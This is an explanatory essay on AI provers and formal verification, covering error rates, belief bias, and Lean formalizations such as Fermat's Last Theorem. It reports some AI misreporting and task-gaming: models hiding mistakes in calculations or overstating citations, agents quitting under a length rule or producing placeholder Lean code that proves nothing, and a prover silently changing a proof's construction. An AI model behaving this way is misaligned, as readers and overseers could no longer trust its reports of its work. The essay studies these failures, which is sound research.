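*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find lemmas for language-model provers, which also need them. The search first finds declarations that resemble the goal, then follows links to the declarations those depend on, so it can find a lemma that shares little wording with the goal. In a test with 810 queries, the first 100 results included the right declaration 94.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the best earlier system. Adding the search to a language model that revises its proofs using Lean's error messages raised the model's success rate by as much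 as 40%.

### What makes a problem suit mechanical search

Some of the problems above suit mechanical search because they are finite or have a decision procedure. Wu's method can in principle settle any geometry problem that it can express as equations. Implications between magma laws have neither advantage, because they also cover infinite magmas and no program can decide them all. But each true implication has a proof made up of finitely many substitutions, and nearly all the false ones in the project fail in some finite magma, so a program can search for a proof or a finite counterexample. The steps are also short and alike, so a program can take millions of them without inventing anything. A test takes little computation, and comparing a few coefficients can reject a whole family of possible counterexamples.

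Mechanical search gets much weaker when no finite counterexample exists. In the Equational Theories Project, about 820 implications hold in every finite magma but fail in some infinite one, so no search through finite tables can refute them.

In SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 competition based on the project, each entry is a program that receives pairs of laws and must return a Lean proof or a counterexample for each pair. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, describes an entry that solved 199 of the 200 official problems and tied for sixth place. When Kissas tested it on 821 implications that nearly all need an infinite counterexample, it solved only 147. All 147 solutions used a single infinite magma that Kissas had built into the program, or that magma's mirror image.

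Fixed rules can also fail, as they did on the one official problem it missed. The program could have run for an hour, but it stopped after about three minutes because each of its methods had reached a preset limit. It had spent some of that time trying to prove an intermediate law that does not follow from the given one.

Calling these searches "mechanical" also leaves out the considerable human judgement behind them. Heule and colleagues credited specially designed rules for choosing which numbers to colour first. People wrote HAGeo's list of promising points, and people decided that ax + by was a good form of operation to try. By the definition used here, these heuristics are intuitions, because people judged them promising without proving that they would work.

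Bolan and colleagues wanted a finite magma in which x = (y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x)) holds but x = x ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)) does not. The program Mace4 took two and a half minutes to rule out every operation table with 10 elements, but it had not finished the search for 11 elements after more than seven hours.

They then noticed that, by the first law, combining y ◇ y with different elements produces every element of the magma, so in a finite magma it never gives the same result twice. With this fact as an extra condition, Mace4 ruled out counterexamples with 11 elements in under five minutes. Adding another known consequence of the law brought the time below one second. The smallest counterexamples have 15 elements. Before the project's members learned to use Mace4 this well, they had constructed one with 232 elements by hand.

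### Have the models of 2026 moved the boundary?

Language models have improved at olympiad geometry. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 IMO problems when Trinh and colleagues asked it for complete proofs in ordinary language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that by the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, in ordinary language and without a deduction engine. HAGeo solved the same geometry problem in under 20 seconds on ordinary processors, so a specialised search can still get the same result with little computing, provided that someone first translates the problem into its language.

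For implications between simple laws, better language models have made little difference so far. The competition let entries consult one, and Kissas's program included it as a last resort but solved the same 199 problems with it switched off. Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026), in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, describe another entry that solved all 1,889 of the competition's public problems without calling a language model, so a model could not have raised its score. They developed the program using those problems, so the perfect score does not predict how it would do on new ones.

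The infinite counterexamples would be a better test, because each may need a new idea. Neither paper tested a 2026 model on them. The Equational Theories Project also left one question about finite magmas open (along with its mirror image). As of December 2025, nearly every method the participants had developed had failed to settle it.

Language models have also started to help build the search programs. Kissas used AI assistants to write code, and Mian and Siddique had help from Claude. Once built, such a program can answer thousands of questions without using the model again.

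Many provers combine learned guessing and mechanical search within a single proof, as AlphaProof did when it left the algebra of the 2020 inequality to `nlinarith`. A model that can call such tools has to recognise which parts of a problem are routine and put them in a form the tool can handle, but it doesn't have to guess each line of a routine calculation.

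## Do AI systems repeat the errors of human mathematical intuition?

A wrong guess does little harm if a formal checker examines it afterwards. But many AI proofs still reach readers as ordinary prose that has not been formally checked. How far to trust these proofs depends on how models go wrong and whether human readers are likely to notice.

People who say that AI makes the same mistakes as mathematicians may mean that it errs about as often, on the same problems, or for the same reasons, such as accepting a weak argument because its conclusion looks true. None of these implies the others. Two students can both score 70% on an exam but miss different questions. They can also miss the same question for different reasons, if one misread it and the other made an arithmetic mistake.

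### How mathematicians have gone wrong

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Anyone testing limits in order would find this true more than 906 million times in a row. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails for some limit, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

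The Mertens conjecture is a similar claim about numbers with no repeated prime factor. Some of these have an even number of prime factors and some an odd number. According to the conjecture, the two counts up to any limit x above 1 differ by less than √x. Thomas Stieltjes suggested this in a letter of 1885 and Franz Mertens in print in 1897. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but their proof did not produce a specific x where it fails, and a later search up to 10^16 found none.

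Alfred Kempe's mistake was different, because his conclusion was true. In 1879 he published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. One step of the proof recolours two chains of countries. Either change is safe on its own, but making one can spoil the other. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which the method fails. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

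Kempe's readers may have checked the argument less carefully because they already believed the theorem. The episode can't confirm this, because the mistake was subtle and might have gone unnoticed just as long in a proof of a surprising result.

### How often do models get proofs wrong?

In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues published *Proof or Bluff?*, in which experts graded models' proofs for that year's six US Mathematical Olympiad problems. The best model scored about 25%, and the others scored below 5%. But four months later, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), OpenAI's and Google's models each scored 35 of 42 points, though the IMO certified only Google's score (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Only about a tenth of the contestants scored that high.

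Research problems are much harder for AI systems than competition problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both answered every question correctly on the 2026 AIME, an American competition that asks only for numerical answers. On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which asks for proofs of research-level results in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 proved 18.1% of them within five runs and Opus 4.8 proved 4.5%.

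In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues counted an AI agent's errors on open problems. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs and has a component that reviews them, both in ordinary language. This component passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded them and reached a definite verdict on 200.

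| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct proof, but of a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 6.5% figure therefore reflects two kinds of failure. Almost a third of the answers were logically correct, but most of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Often Aletheia chose the wrong one of two standard meanings of a term because Feng and colleagues had not given it the definitions on the Erdős problems website. In other cases, the error was in the website's listing or in Erdős's own statement of the problem. For example, Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as listed, but Erdős had misstated it in a paper. Of the 13 answers to the intended question, nine were to problems that already had solutions in the literature.

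The 137 flawed proofs are better evidence about mathematical judgement, since each had passed Aletheia's own review. But they are hard to compare with a human error rate, because a mathematician who fails to solve an open problem usually writes nothing, whereas Aletheia answered everything it was asked and its reviewer sorted the answers afterwards.

Human graders were not always sure either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original proof for Problem 1051, which at one step cited "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four accepted this and the fifth considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

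First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so the organizers know that each has a fairly short proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten such problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which often meant adding missing citations. A verdict of major revisions meant that the approach might work but needed a lot of repair.

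| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 submissions passed. The first two systems call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times and have it check its work, while Momus uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs and caused ProofCouncil to lose its answer to Problem 6.

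Four months later the scores were much higher. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine of ten new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors in every submission. The scoring now deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave blank any problems they could not solve. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some blank.

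OpenAI posted a much larger sample of 722 manuscripts about 372 problems on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

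These counts include only the mistakes found in the first four days. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so undiscovered errors are more likely among the others. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. It had also given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, so the manuscripts do not show how often the model's attempts fail.

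A fair comparison would require mathematicians and models to attempt the same problems under the same conditions. The IMO comes close, and the leading models have made fewer errors there than most contestants since 2025. First Proof does not provide a human error rate, because it accepted a problem only if the contributor had already solved it and a referee had checked the solution. The AI systems in the October test had failure rates ranging from 10% to 100%, so anyone claiming that "AI" errs about as often as people has to specify which system they mean.

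### Do they fail on the same problems?

The contributors to First Proof's second batch also described how hard they had found their own problems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on Problem 6, which concerns lattices, and two of the three systems that answered it produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth spent a third of his normal working time for about two weeks on Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, but no system made substantial progress on it. Ten problems are too few to measure a correlation, but a problem's difficulty for its author was clearly a poor guide to its difficulty for the systems here.

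Similarity to published work was a better one. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently solved after working on it on and off for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the proof could do the same fairly quickly, and that someone who did not know it might need years.

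Problem 7 at first misled Sucharit Sarkar and his two co-authors, who wrote it. The problem is to determine whether a shape built from diagrams of crossing curves is contractible, which means that it can shrink continuously to a point. They took about an hour to prove that every loop in the shape can shrink to a point. They spent another two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. An ordinary sphere shows how this can happen, since any loop on it can shrink to a point but the sphere as a whole can't.

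All four AI systems gave correct counterexamples, and ProofCouncil proved that the shape in its example is a sphere. Some may have tried to prove the false claim first, as the authors did, but none submitted such a proof.

In Problem 3, however, a model made a generalization much like Pólya's. In this problem, some weights add up to 1, and each is selected independently with probability p. The goal is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the selected ones add up to p or more with probability at least p. Momus proved that 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have this property, then asserted that the only other value that does is 0. ProofCouncil proved that some others do, including 2/7, and the contributors proved that every p up to 10^-46 does.

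#### The unit distance conjecture

The clearest case of a model going against expert expectation involves a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given N points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid give 12 pairs, but a less obvious arrangement gives 18. Take three copies of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, placed so that matching corners are also 1 apart. Each point is then 1 away from four others, two in its own triangle and one in each of the other triangles, which gives 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs.

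For large N, Erdős found grids with more than N^(1 + c/log log N) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as N grows. He conjectured that no arrangement can avoid this, so for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs is at most a constant times N^(1+ε).

According to Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, most mathematicians who looked at the conjecture assumed it was true and tried to prove it. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. The model's construction flattens a highly symmetrical grid from a higher-dimensional space into the plane. This gives more than N^(1+ε) pairs, with ε about 6.24 × 10^-38. The mathematician Will Sawin later raised ε to 0.014.

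Ignoring constant factors, the number of points N must have about 5 × 10^36 digits for N^ε to reach 2 with the original value of ε. With Sawin's value, N must be about 3 × 10^21. Nobody could have seen the effect by drawing small examples or running a computer search. As with Pólya's conjecture, the cases people could examine were a poor guide to the rest.

It is harder to tell whether the model had better intuition than the specialists. Devlin attributes its success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persistently applying methods that mathematicians already knew. A program can do this without judging which answer is more likely, because it can try both to prove and to disprove a statement, as AlphaProof did in training. A mathematician with a year to spend has good reason to pursue the answer that seems more likely.

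#### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later a model refuted another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It is about maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region, is 1 everywhere for this map. Another polynomial map undoes it, taking (u, v) to (u − v², v). Keller conjectured that every polynomial map, with complex numbers as coordinates, has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

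According to Adamczewski and Bloom, on July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. Such a counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no inverse can exist.

Specialists had disagreed more about this conjecture. Many mathematicians had announced proofs that turned out to be wrong, but Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, had titled a 1997 paper *To Believe or Not to Believe*. The counterexample therefore settled a disagreement more than it overturned a consensus.

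Other refutations were similar. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists a 1981 question in logic that Gemini Deep Think answered negatively, and GPT-6 Astra's refutation of Erdős's first problem contradicted a 1931 conjecture. But successes like these are a biased sample. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's remark in a lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." A model that tried to refute every famous conjecture would sometimes beat the experts even if its expectations were no better than theirs. OpenAI's October release at least gives a total, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among its 372 results.

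Together, Problem 7 and the unit distance result show that models don't always fail where people do. But models may still share some human errors. A model asked whether a conjecture holds, without being asked for a proof or a disproof, may well repeat the majority view of the papers it was trained on.

### Do they fail for the same reasons?

Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Consider these two arguments:

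- All multiples of 4 are even, and some squares are even, so some squares are multiples of 4.
- All multiples of 4 are even, and some primes are even, so some primes are multiples of 4.

Both arguments have the same invalid form. The first has a true conclusion, because 16 is a square and a multiple of 4, and the second has a false one. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Experiments like this can isolate the effect of believability, which Kempe's history cannot, because they vary the conclusion while keeping the logic the same.

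In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave logical reasoning problems to people and language models. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with ordinary knowledge. The models' confidence on individual problems was also related to how long people took to answer them.

The resemblance was weaker on a puzzle called the Wason selection task. The solver sees four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choices are the vowel and the odd number, but people often choose the vowel and the even number. The larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

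Similar errors can also have different causes, so Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi (2025) examined the internal activity of language models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They found that the models represent "this argument is valid" and "this statement is plausible" in similar ways. When they strengthened the signal for plausibility, the models' judgements of validity shifted. Models in which the two signals overlapped more had a stronger belief bias.

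This is direct evidence that plausibility can make a model misjudge an argument, but the arguments were only a few lines long, and the models were weaker than those that now write research proofs. A model that works through many pages before answering has more chances to notice that a conclusion does not follow.

#### Proofs of false statements

In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested models on longer proofs. They changed about 500 problems from recent competitions into plausible but false statements, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the test, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

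Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that a model defers to its user. A request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, so a model might be relying on the request rather than its own judgement. A student given a misprinted exam question may do the same.

Newer evidence comes from the second batch of First Proof, in which problems 1, 7 and 8 asked yes-or-no questions without suggesting an answer. The referees reported that two of the 12 submissions, both from Momus, tried to prove the wrong answer. This rate is lower than in BrokenMath, but the sample is tiny, the models are different and the problems are harder, so the comparison can't show how much the wording matters.

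#### Gaps at the hardest step

The referees noticed a more common pattern in the failed submissions. Many covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest step, perhaps saying that it followed from "standard arguments". Others cited a paper that did not contain the result they needed. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and then deduced the statement from that theorem.

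Some of the missing steps were probably true. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. This resembles the history of Dirichlet's principle, where mathematicians had a true conclusion long before they had a valid argument. On Problem 3, however, the Moonshot submission relied on a lemma that the reviewers refuted with an explicit counterexample.

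Someone convinced that a theorem is true may well assume that a missing step is true too. Belief bias could therefore produce this pattern, but so could pressure to deliver a finished proof. OpenAI's prompt for the second batch included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Training that rewards complete-looking answers could have a similar effect. Some submissions from the other systems were explicitly presented as partial.

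The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks these errors differ from those of students. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says that students make mistakes unintentionally, but that "The models are not very honest." The article describes models that exaggerate what a published theorem proves, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation where readers are likely to miss it. A submission to Problem 5 made the first kind of error, citing a theorem as if it held for every starting point when it allows some exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

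Calling a model dishonest implies that it internally represents a step as wrong but presents it as right. The text of a proof can't establish that. A student who writes "clearly" before a step they can't justify may be bluffing or may believe the step is right, and the grader can't tell which from the word.

Models also grade proofs too leniently. *QEDBench* (2026) found that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 consistently gave university-level proofs higher grades than human experts did. Aletheia's reviewer made the same kind of mistake when it passed 137 flawed proofs. But leniency alone does not show belief bias, because a grader that misses errors whether or not it believes the conclusion would also give high scores.

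One could test this more directly by attaching the same flawed argument to a true theorem and to an equally plausible statement that experts know is false. If a model that can identify which statement is true accepts the argument more often when the theorem is true, its belief in the conclusion is affecting its judgement. The studies of short arguments already use this design, and they support the claim that models and people share belief bias. The claim is plausible but unproven for the long proofs that current models write.

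## What happens to a wrong step when a checker is in the loop?

A wrong step in an informal proof stays there until a reader notices it. In a formal proof, Lean won't accept the result until a person or program removes, repairs or works around the step. The fix can be as simple as correcting a name, or it can mean replacing part of a published argument.

### A lemma that does not exist

Acharya and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 miniF2F problems including Fermat's little theorem, which says that a prime p divides a^p − a for every whole number a. In one attempt, the model first proved that a ≤ a^p, which is necessary because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The model then tried to switch to remainders modulo p using a lemma called `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff_dvd`. Mathlib has no lemma of that name, and Lean rejected the line with the message "Unknown constant".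 Four of the model's first five attempts used a name that doesn't exist.

The search system, VERITAS, kept the steps before the rejected line and searched Mathlib for names similar to the one in that line. It found `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff`, the lemma that a number is 0 modulo p exactly when p divides it. The model used this lemma in its next proof, which Lean accepted. In a trial on ten other theorems, the model invented a name in 32 cases and then used one of the suggested names in 23 of them.

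An invented reference is harder to catch in a prose proof than in Lean, because a referee has to open the cited paper and look for the theorem, while Lean looks up every name automatically.

### What a rejection means

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports the line where the proof failed, an error message and often the goal at that point. The table shows what Lean reported for the 69 theorems that Haiku failed to prove in its first five attempts. A theorem can appear in several rows because different attempts failed in different ways.

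| Lean's report on at least one attempt | Theorems |
|---|---|
| An automated arithmetic tactic could not finish a step | 46 |
| Every step was valid, but goals remained | 41 |
| A lemma name did not exist | 14 |
| The types did not match | 13 |
| The proof exceeded a recursion limit | 8 |

A step that triggers one of these reports may still be true. For example, the bound on which all five attempts at the earlier square-and-cube problem failed was true. VERITAS also has a program that replaces a failed step with standard tactics and tries to finish incomplete proofs in the same way. The program completed ten of the rejected proofs before the language model wrote anything new.

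Showing that a step is false requires a counterexample or a proof of the opposite. Kevin Buzzard describes such a case in his Xena blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He had two language models write an introduction to finite flat group schemes, a topic in algebraic geometry, and gave it to the company Logos to formalize. Logos's tool returned an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, a mistake Buzzard had missed when he read the text. He found the counterexample much more useful than being told that an argument was hard to follow.

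A model's guess that a statement is false is less reliable. VERITAS asks a language model whether each remaining theorem is false as stated. The model flagged 9 theorems in one run and 12 in another, and the search later proved one of them.

### A map that was not injective

Paul Erdős asked how many members of a set of m positive integers can always be paired with multiples of themselves in any open interval of length 2M, where M is the largest member. Each multiple can be used only once. Van Doorn, Li and Tang proved in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (2026) that the answer is 2√m, rounded up, or m if that is smaller. For example, a set of nine numbers always allows six pairs.

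GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed the main idea, which is to cut the interval into two halves of length M and assign each number a in the set a pair of its multiples, one from each half. Since a is at most M, it has a multiple in the left half. If u is the largest such multiple, then u + a is in the right half, and the pair is (u, u + a). The two entries differ by a, so the map is injective, meaning that different numbers always get different pairs.

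Any k numbers from the set have, say, L multiples in the left half and R in the right. There are only L × R possible pairs, so k is at most L × R. This means L + R is at least 2√k, and a standard theorem about matchings gives the lower bound.

This argument fails when the interval begins at a multiple of M, because the only multiple of M inside it is then the midpoint, b. The proof reserves b for M, so any other number that divides b needs a different pair. GPT-5.4 Pro's draft had a rule for these numbers, but the resulting map was not injective.

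Van Doorn and colleagues do not state that rule, but an obvious candidate can give two numbers the same pair. Suppose each number a that divides b gets the pair (b − a, b + a). If the set is 1, 2 and 5 and the interval runs from 0 to 10, then b is 5. The number 1 divides 5, so it gets (4, 6). The number 2 does not divide 5, so it follows the original rule and also gets (4, 6).

The authors gave the draft to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, which produced a complete Lean proof. They noticed only afterwards that the map in the draft was not injective. "This was of course worrying, but also confusing", they write, since the formal proof was already finished. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language to find out what had happened.

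Aristotle had replaced the map. The new map uses (b − 2a, b + 2a) if 2a is less than M and does not divide b, and (b − a, b + a) otherwise. In the example, it gives 1 the pair (3, 7), which doesn't clash with (4, 6). The published paper uses Aristotle's map.

Lean could not have accepted a proof that the first map was injective, but Aristotle, a second proposer, repaired the first proposer's mistake by supplying a new map. The authors could overlook the repair because the map appears only inside the proof, so changing it left the theorem's statement the same.

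### Is the paper wrong, or the translation?

Formalizing a research paper in Lean can require hundreds of lemmas. When one fails, the mistake may be in the paper or in the formal version. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that tries to determine which. One agent first writes the whole paper as a Lean file in which every lemma has a statement but no proof. Others then prove one lemma each and cannot change its statement. Before starting, they compare the statement with the prose version and test it on simple cases. In one instance, substituting values into an estimate gave 1 ≤ 0, so the estimate was false as stated.

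An agent that finds a problem reports it to a repair agent, which reads the original paper and decides where the fault lies. In the largest run, the repair agent attributed 26 faults to the system's own translation and 6 to the paper. Those 6 included compressed steps, such as "a routine calculation" that took about 14 lemmas.

Another run found a real gap in a 2026 paper that generalizes Erdős Problem 1051. The proof chooses a position R in a sequence, takes the last position P before R at which a_n is less than e^n, and then assumes that a_n is at least e^n from P + 1 to R + 1. But the choice of R guarantees this only at R + 1, and a_R may be less than e^R. The repair was to allow P to equal R.

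In an earlier version of the system, the repair agent did not have the paper, and it responded to failed lemmas by inventing new ones unrelated to the paper's argument. The proving agents could also give up on a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a certain length, and they used this rule as an excuse to stop. After about 12 days and 137 reported problems, the system had proved none of the four main theorems. Zhang and colleagues then gave the repair agent the paper, changed the rule about giving up, and started again. The new run proved all four theorems in about three days, with 16 reported problems.

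### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics or other Lean code.

*Prove2Me* (2026), by Columbia University's DAPLab, explains that the first attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The project then switched to the Prove2Me platform, which DAPLab helped build. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and records which other theorems the proof uses. An agent can prove one theorem while assuming others that are still unproved, so dozens of agents can work at the same time. The final proof used 29,511 theorems on the platform and about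 13 million lines of Lean.

Lean does not reject a false statement that nobody has proved yet, and agents may already be writing valid proofs that depend on it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a new statement was true before anyone worked on it. These reviews were informal, and some were wrong.

On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone had tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening an agent realized it had approved a different false lemma by assuming that if r times f equals r times g, then f equals g. This can fail on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had caught a similar mistake in its own work.

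Correcting a false statement could be quick. On the ninth day, agents found one at 10:10 a.m. and by 12:54 p.m. had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

The platform checked each proof separately, so it could have accepted two theorems whose proofs each assumed the other, which would leave both unproved. A final check therefore recompiled everything, confirmed that no proofs were circular, and looked for extra axioms. Two independent checking programs also accepted the proof.

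### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the proof in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

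People already knew that the literature on the classification of finite simple groups could contain large gaps. Mathematicians announced the classification in 1983, but filling one gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article from 虎嗅网. Axiom says most of the errors that the formalization exposed were minor, though the article counts 34 major logical discrepancies.

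The most serious error was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps of the classification. 虎嗅网 reports that a 1986 proof by Walter relied on the claim that certain operations never lead outside a given family of groups. The claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, to fill the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) states that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

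The counterexample is stronger evidence of a mistake than a failed formalization would be, because specialists can check it without Lean. The mistake had been in print for 40 years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they followed the original proof except at this point, where they took a different route. The Lean proof therefore supports the classification, but it doesn't show that every argument in the 500 articles is correct. Agents may have replaced other faulty steps without anyone noticing, as Aristotle did with the map.

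### The costs

A correct argument can fail the check just because it depends on mathematics that nobody has formalized. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., a company that formalizes proofs with AI, told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas.

When Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, their agents wrote code that compiled but proved nothing useful. The disproof relies on deep results in algebraic number theory, almost none of which were in Mathlib, and the team's system does not allow unproved results as axioms. The agents invented a dummy object to stand in for a number field and filled in a key step with placeholder values, and the run got stuck.

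The disproof was nevertheless correct. According to Xena, a company called Logical Intelligence took less than a week to formalize a version that assumed the missing number theory. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization, which the company's model Sol had written under his guidance. It took three weeks and is 1.2 million lines of Lean, about half the size of Mathlib.

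Aristotle also failed on both papers that LeanMarathon formalized, after 40 hours on one and 24 hours on the other. Math, Inc. had already formalized the main theorem Aristotle attempted from the second paper. A failed formalization is therefore poor evidence against a proof, unless it produces a counterexample.

The amount of work needed to formalize a proof varies widely. In July 2026 Buzzard received a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's and refused to read it until someone had formalized it. Claude Fable formalized it in four hours, and Buzzard needed less than five minutes to check the result. LeanMarathon's three successful runs cost about $1,070 for 258 lemmas and theorems, or roughly $4 each. Anthropic says the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion tokens of model output.

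The prose may also no longer match the formal proof. If van Doorn and colleagues had published the original draft alongside Aristotle's code, readers would have had a valid formal proof next to a faulty explanation of it. LeanMarathon guards against some mismatches by requiring the prose to cite exactly the lemmas that the Lean proof uses. But that check would probably have missed the faulty map, since a proof can use the same lemmas with either map.

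### Does checking make the proposer more reliable?

A checker such as Lean might only filter out the model's mistakes, with the model making as many as before. A stronger claim is that working with a checker leads the model to make fewer mistakes.

Even the value of filtering is hard to measure from published papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 all lacked Lean code. But only about 45% of the 722 manuscripts had any, so if Lean made no difference, three independent withdrawals would all lack it about one time in six. These withdrawals weren't independent, since one sign error invalidated all three manuscripts, so they are even weaker evidence that Lean helped.

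In the VERITAS experiments, Acharya and colleagues hid the rejected attempts and error messages from the model. The number of theorems it proved fell only from 212 to 208 with Haiku, and from 202 to 197 with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so this feedback helped a little. Even without it, the search kept the steps Lean had accepted, which a simple filter would have discarded along with the failed proof. In the full system, 16 of the 37 proofs that the search added with Haiku began with steps from a rejected attempt.

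Lean therefore does more than filter out wrong steps, but it doesn't change the model that produces them. In the Fermat project, agents were still approving false lemmas on the eleventh day, after Lean had accepted thousands of their proofs.

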